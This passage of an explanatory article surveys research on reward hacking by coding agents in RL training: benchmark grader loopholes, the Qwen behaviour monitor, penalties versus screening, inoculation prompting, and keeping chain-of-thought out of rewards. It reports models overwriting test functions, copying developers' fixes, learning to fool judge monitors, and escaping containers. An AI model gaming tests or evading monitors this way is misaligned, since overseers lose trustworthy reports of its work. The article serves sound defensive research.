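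Finally, the grader should run in an environment the agent can't write to, and it shouldn't accept a result that the agent's code could have altered. This is easy when the agent is writing a compiler, because the grader can run the compiler separately and check its output. It is harder when the agent is writing a library function, because a unit test usually runs in the same process as the code it checks.

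### How often benchmarks break these rules

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack, an auditing agent, to find loopholes in ten agent benchmarks. The table shows the main flaws behind its exploits. Four benchmarks have two main flaws each, so the numbers add up to more than ten.

| Main flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| The grader trusts output that the agent could have changed | 4 |
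| The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| The grader runs code that the agent supplies | 2 |
| The grader matches text too loosely | 1 |
| The scoring rules have gaps | 1 |

Six of the ten benchmarks have one or both of the first two flaws, which leave grading within the agent's reach. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and a few of the broad ones caused nearly all the damage.

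Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The original exploits almost always stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. Only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified remained highly exploitable. The patches failed mainly where the flaw was in the benchmark's design, for example where the agent and the grader ran in the same process.

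On the four benchmarks with better designs, including SWE-bench Pro, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to below 10%. For WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop computer use, the share reached zero within three rounds, although a stronger or differently built attacker than BenchJack might still find exploits. The audit covered benchmarks, but a training environment that reuses a benchmark's grading program also inherits that program's flaws.

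### What held-out tests add

Held-out tests, which the agent can't see or run, expose programs that only store the answers to the visible tests, such as the fake C compiler that Zhao and colleagues found. They also expose genuine implementations whose features work separately but not together.

However, held-out tests can't detect every kind of gaming:

| Shortcut | Do held-out tests stop it? |
|---|---|
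| Storing the answers to visible tests | Yes |
| Weakening a visible test | Yes, if the agent can't change the hidden ones |
| Changing how the grader reports results | No |
| Copying the developers' fix | No, because the fix works |
| Using a rule that happens to fit all the test cases | No |

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting gaming, contains three examples of the last kind. Claude Sonnet 4 used a rule of thumb that wasn't a general solution, but it passed both the visible and the held-out tests because the test cases were poorly chosen.

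Hidden tests also lose some of their independence when they determine the reward. The agent never reads them, but over thousands of attempts it learns which patches pass. In the pandas task that required a particular warning, training favoured the developers' wording. Detecting this requires another set of tests that never affects the reward. Those tests have to be correct too, so the trainer should first run them on the reference patch, as Rajan did.

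### The Qwen behaviour monitor

Some tasks need network access, which can let an agent copy an existing fix that would pass any fair test. *The Verification Horizon* describes a behaviour monitor that the Qwen Team added to its training for these cases. The system logs each attempt's commands, network access, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch. The monitor checks this log against a set of patterns, each of which specifies the evidence to look for, the information the agent might have obtained, and the response. The patterns cover behaviour such as searching for the original pull request and opening a web page that shows the merged changes.

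When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the system applies a token-level penalty, which can target the step that broke the rule. A penalty on the whole attempt would lower the advantage of the honest steps too. In the previous section's trace, the token-level penalty could discourage the agent from opening the newer commit without discouraging it from reading `duration.py` or running the tests. The trainer can identify the offending step from the log, so it doesn't have to solve the usual credit assignment problem.

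The team updates the patterns throughout training. After each interval, it samples recent attempts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searches the sample for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the pattern set for the next interval.

The team compared a Qwen-Turbo model trained with the monitor to one trained without it. The table shows averages over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual version of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

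| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and triggered it (gamed passes) | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it (clean passes) | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Gamed passes almost disappeared and clean passes rose by 20 points, but the total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have chosen the model that games the tests.

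Clean passes rose because far more attempts counted as honest, meaning that they didn't trigger the monitor. The pass rate among those attempts was lower with monitored training, at about 61% (60.53 out of 98.69), than without it, at about 65% (40.22 out of 62.24). The model may still have become better at repairing code, since the unmonitored model may have worked honestly mainly on easy tasks. Some of the gain also came from preventing a decline, because the unmonitored model's clean pass rate fell sharply late in training.

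The same monitor penalised certain patterns in training and then counted how often they appeared, so a shortcut it can't detect would count as a clean pass. A more independent test would compare both models' total pass rates with no network access and no trace of the fix in the container. The model trained with the monitor should then have the higher pass rate.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) argues for a monitor that flags shortcuts whether or not the attempt passes, and uses this approach to build a lightweight training penalty from 173,561 labelled coding attempts. Without a penalty, a failed shortcut gets the same reward as an honest failure, so training on a group of failed attempts does not favour honest work.

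### Penalties, screening and accuracy

*Steering RL Training* compares several countermeasures in one small environment. The model, Qwen3-4B, answered LeetCode programming problems in a single response, with its reasoning mode off. The environment had a deliberate loophole that let the model's answer replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of answers. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and by the end of training it gamed 79% of test problems.

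The researchers tried two ways of using a monitor. With a penalty, a flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct solution would have earned. With screening, flagged answers had no effect on training. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds.

With a monitor that was always right, both methods worked. Gaming fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some gaming remained even though screening removed every gamed answer, because some correct answers also replaced the test function unnecessarily. The monitor didn't count these as gaming, so they kept their full reward and replacing the function became more common. This supports *HACKTRACE*'s argument for flagging attempts at a shortcut, whatever their outcome.

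Realistic monitors made more errors. A probe trained on the model's activations to recognise gaming was about 80% accurate during training. The model learned to game in none of the three runs that used the probe as a penalty, but it did in one run that used the probe for screening. A language-model judge was only about 50% accurate, because it flagged many honest answers as well as most gamed ones. Using the judge as a penalty still gave some protection, but the model learned to game in two of the three runs that used it for screening.

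Models trained with less accurate monitors generally solved fewer problems. When a monitor wrongly flags good code, a penalty discourages that code, since GRPO applies the penalty to the whole answer, while screening only discards the answer. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with a penalty. But screening can fail abruptly if the monitor removes most of a batch, because a few gamed answers that slip through can then dominate the update.

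### How large a penalty has to be

In one run, the model learned to game the tests even though the monitor caught 90% of gamed answers, because the penalty only cancelled the reward for passing. A properly formatted answer received 0.5, passing the tests added 3, and being caught subtracted 3, so a gamed answer that was caught still received 0.5, the same as a properly formatted answer that failed the tests.

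| Answer | Reward with a penalty of 3 | Reward with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamed and caught (90%) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gamed and missed (10%) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gamed, on average | 0.8 | −0.1 |

With a penalty of 3, a gamed answer that was caught scored no worse than an honest failure, so gaming was worth trying on any problem the model couldn't solve. If we ignore false alarms, an honest answer with a chance h of passing gets an average reward of 0.5 + 3h. Gaming therefore had the higher average reward whenever h was below 10%.

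If a monitor catches a share r of gamed answers, the penalty must exceed 3/r to deter gaming on problems that the model never solves. At r = 0.5, the penalty must exceed 6. But a larger penalty increases the damage from false alarms.

### What ten runs changed

Most runs in this experiment either avoided gaming entirely or ended up gaming 40% to 60% of problems. Three runs are too few to measure a method with such uneven results, because a method that fails in a third of runs would still succeed in all three about 30% of the time. It would succeed in all of ten runs less than 2% of the time.

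*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten seeds and twice as many training steps. This time, the model still learned to game the tests in most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty.

Much of the difference is probably because the earlier monitors were built using information about the loophole. The earlier probe was trained on examples of it, and the earlier judge's prompt described it. The new probe was trained on other datasets, and the new judge was given only a general description of gaming. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on gamed answers from the environment itself, it suppressed gaming again, but this method requires the developer to have already seen the loophole.

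A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels, and these did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit mistakes that a judge makes consistently, but not random ones. Under the judge's penalty, the share of gamed answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge missed such answers slightly more often. The model's new habits also fooled three judges not used in its training. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training.

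The follow-up also changes the comparison between penalties and screening. A probe penalty shifted the model's activations in a way that lowered the probe's score. Screening prevented this shift, although the model could still exploit mistakes the probe had from the start. Screening brought no benefit with language-model judges. Light penalties didn't stop gaming, while under the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

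Training on easier problems reduced test gaming, even without a monitor. All ten runs on hard problems learned to game the tests, compared with six of ten on an easier set. The untrained model solved about 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easier one, so honest work was more likely to earn a reward on the easier set.

Both studies used one small model that wrote single answers, and a loophole that the researchers could label exactly. An agent working in a repository has many more shortcuts available, including some that nobody has thought of. The results are therefore better evidence of how monitors can fail than of which settings to use for a large coding agent.

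### Permission to use the shortcut

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model in the training prompt that it may use the shortcut, or even asks it to, then removes this prompt when the model is in use. This is meant to teach the model to game tests when asked, rather than as a general habit.

*Steering RL Training* found only partial protection. In some runs, the model rarely gamed the tests once the prompt was removed, while in others it did so almost as much as with no protection. The most protective prompt, which described the loophole explicitly, also reduced coding performance the most. Such a prompt is also hard to write for a shortcut that the developer doesn't know about.

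*Countdown-Code* (2026) reached a similar result in another small test environment. Inoculation, penalties and cleaner training data all kept gaming below 20%, but only penalties and cleaner data preserved the model's honest performance. With gamed attempts removed from the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, gaming stayed near zero throughout training. Cleaning the data requires a reliable check of the examples once, whereas a penalty requires a reliable check of every attempt.

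Inoculation prompting may still be useful because Anthropic found that it made gaming less likely to lead to other misconduct. *Steering RL Training* didn't measure this effect. A developer might therefore use inoculation prompting in case some gaming gets past the other measures.

### Keeping reasoning text out of the reward

Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought (CoT), often contains the clearest evidence of gaming. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a language model detected gaming by coding agents much better when it could read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs. Lowering the reward whenever the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat can make the text less informative without ending the cheating.

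*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning may contain what training discourages a model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding reasoning from automated graders. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this is in guidelines the company published in September 2026, which also include reviews of training data and penalties for exploiting test environments.

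A grader that can't see the reasoning may mistake a shortcut for ordinary work, so some gaming goes unpunished. But the reasoning remains more useful to reviewers who have no influence on the reward. They can use it to find and repair a leaky task, so that the shortcut stops working for every later attempt. The Qwen monitor is broadly compatible with this approach, since the evidence it logs consists of actions and the final patch.

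Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's reasoning can become less revealing even when penalties are based only on its output. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models.

Developers have also broken the rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of some recent models during training. It reported no clear loss of information in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, but said it would expect one under enough pressure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in its published review. It also described an error at Anthropic, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, that exposed about 8% of reasoning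 texts to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. These incidents give some evidence that limited exposure does little harm, but they don't show that a deliberate penalty on the reasoning would be safe.

### Rebuilding verifiers or fixing environments once

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers rather than rely on securing the environment at the start.

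The case for rebuilding is strongest for monitors and judges. Wong and colleagues' judges became less accurate within a single training run, although nobody had changed them. The Qwen Team had already deleted later commits and restricted network access when its agents turned to other ways of finding solutions. However, the team compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it would need a third run that kept the original patterns throughout to find out whether the updates mattered.

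The case for fixing the environment is strongest where a developer can remove the shortcut completely. If the container has no copy of the fix, even a very capable agent can't find one there. BenchJack's results suggest that repeated patching is a poor substitute for good design, since new exploits kept appearing where the agent and grader shared a process. Wong and colleagues similarly conclude that monitoring is "not a substitute for careful environment design".

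But blocking an agent's access to information is less permanent than deleting the information. Cutting off the network works only as long as the agent isn't able to break out of its container. Even a well-isolated environment therefore has to be tested again as models improve, and OpenAI now has its strongest models continually try to escape from its training systems. No environment can stop a model from remembering a fix it saw in earlier training, or fill the gaps in an incomplete test suite.

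The Qwen Team's thesis is therefore convincing for verifiers that rely on judgement or a list of known tricks, but too broad as a claim about every part of a reward. It makes sense to fix the environment first, because a monitor then has fewer shortcuts to detect, and any it misses are less likely to earn a reward.
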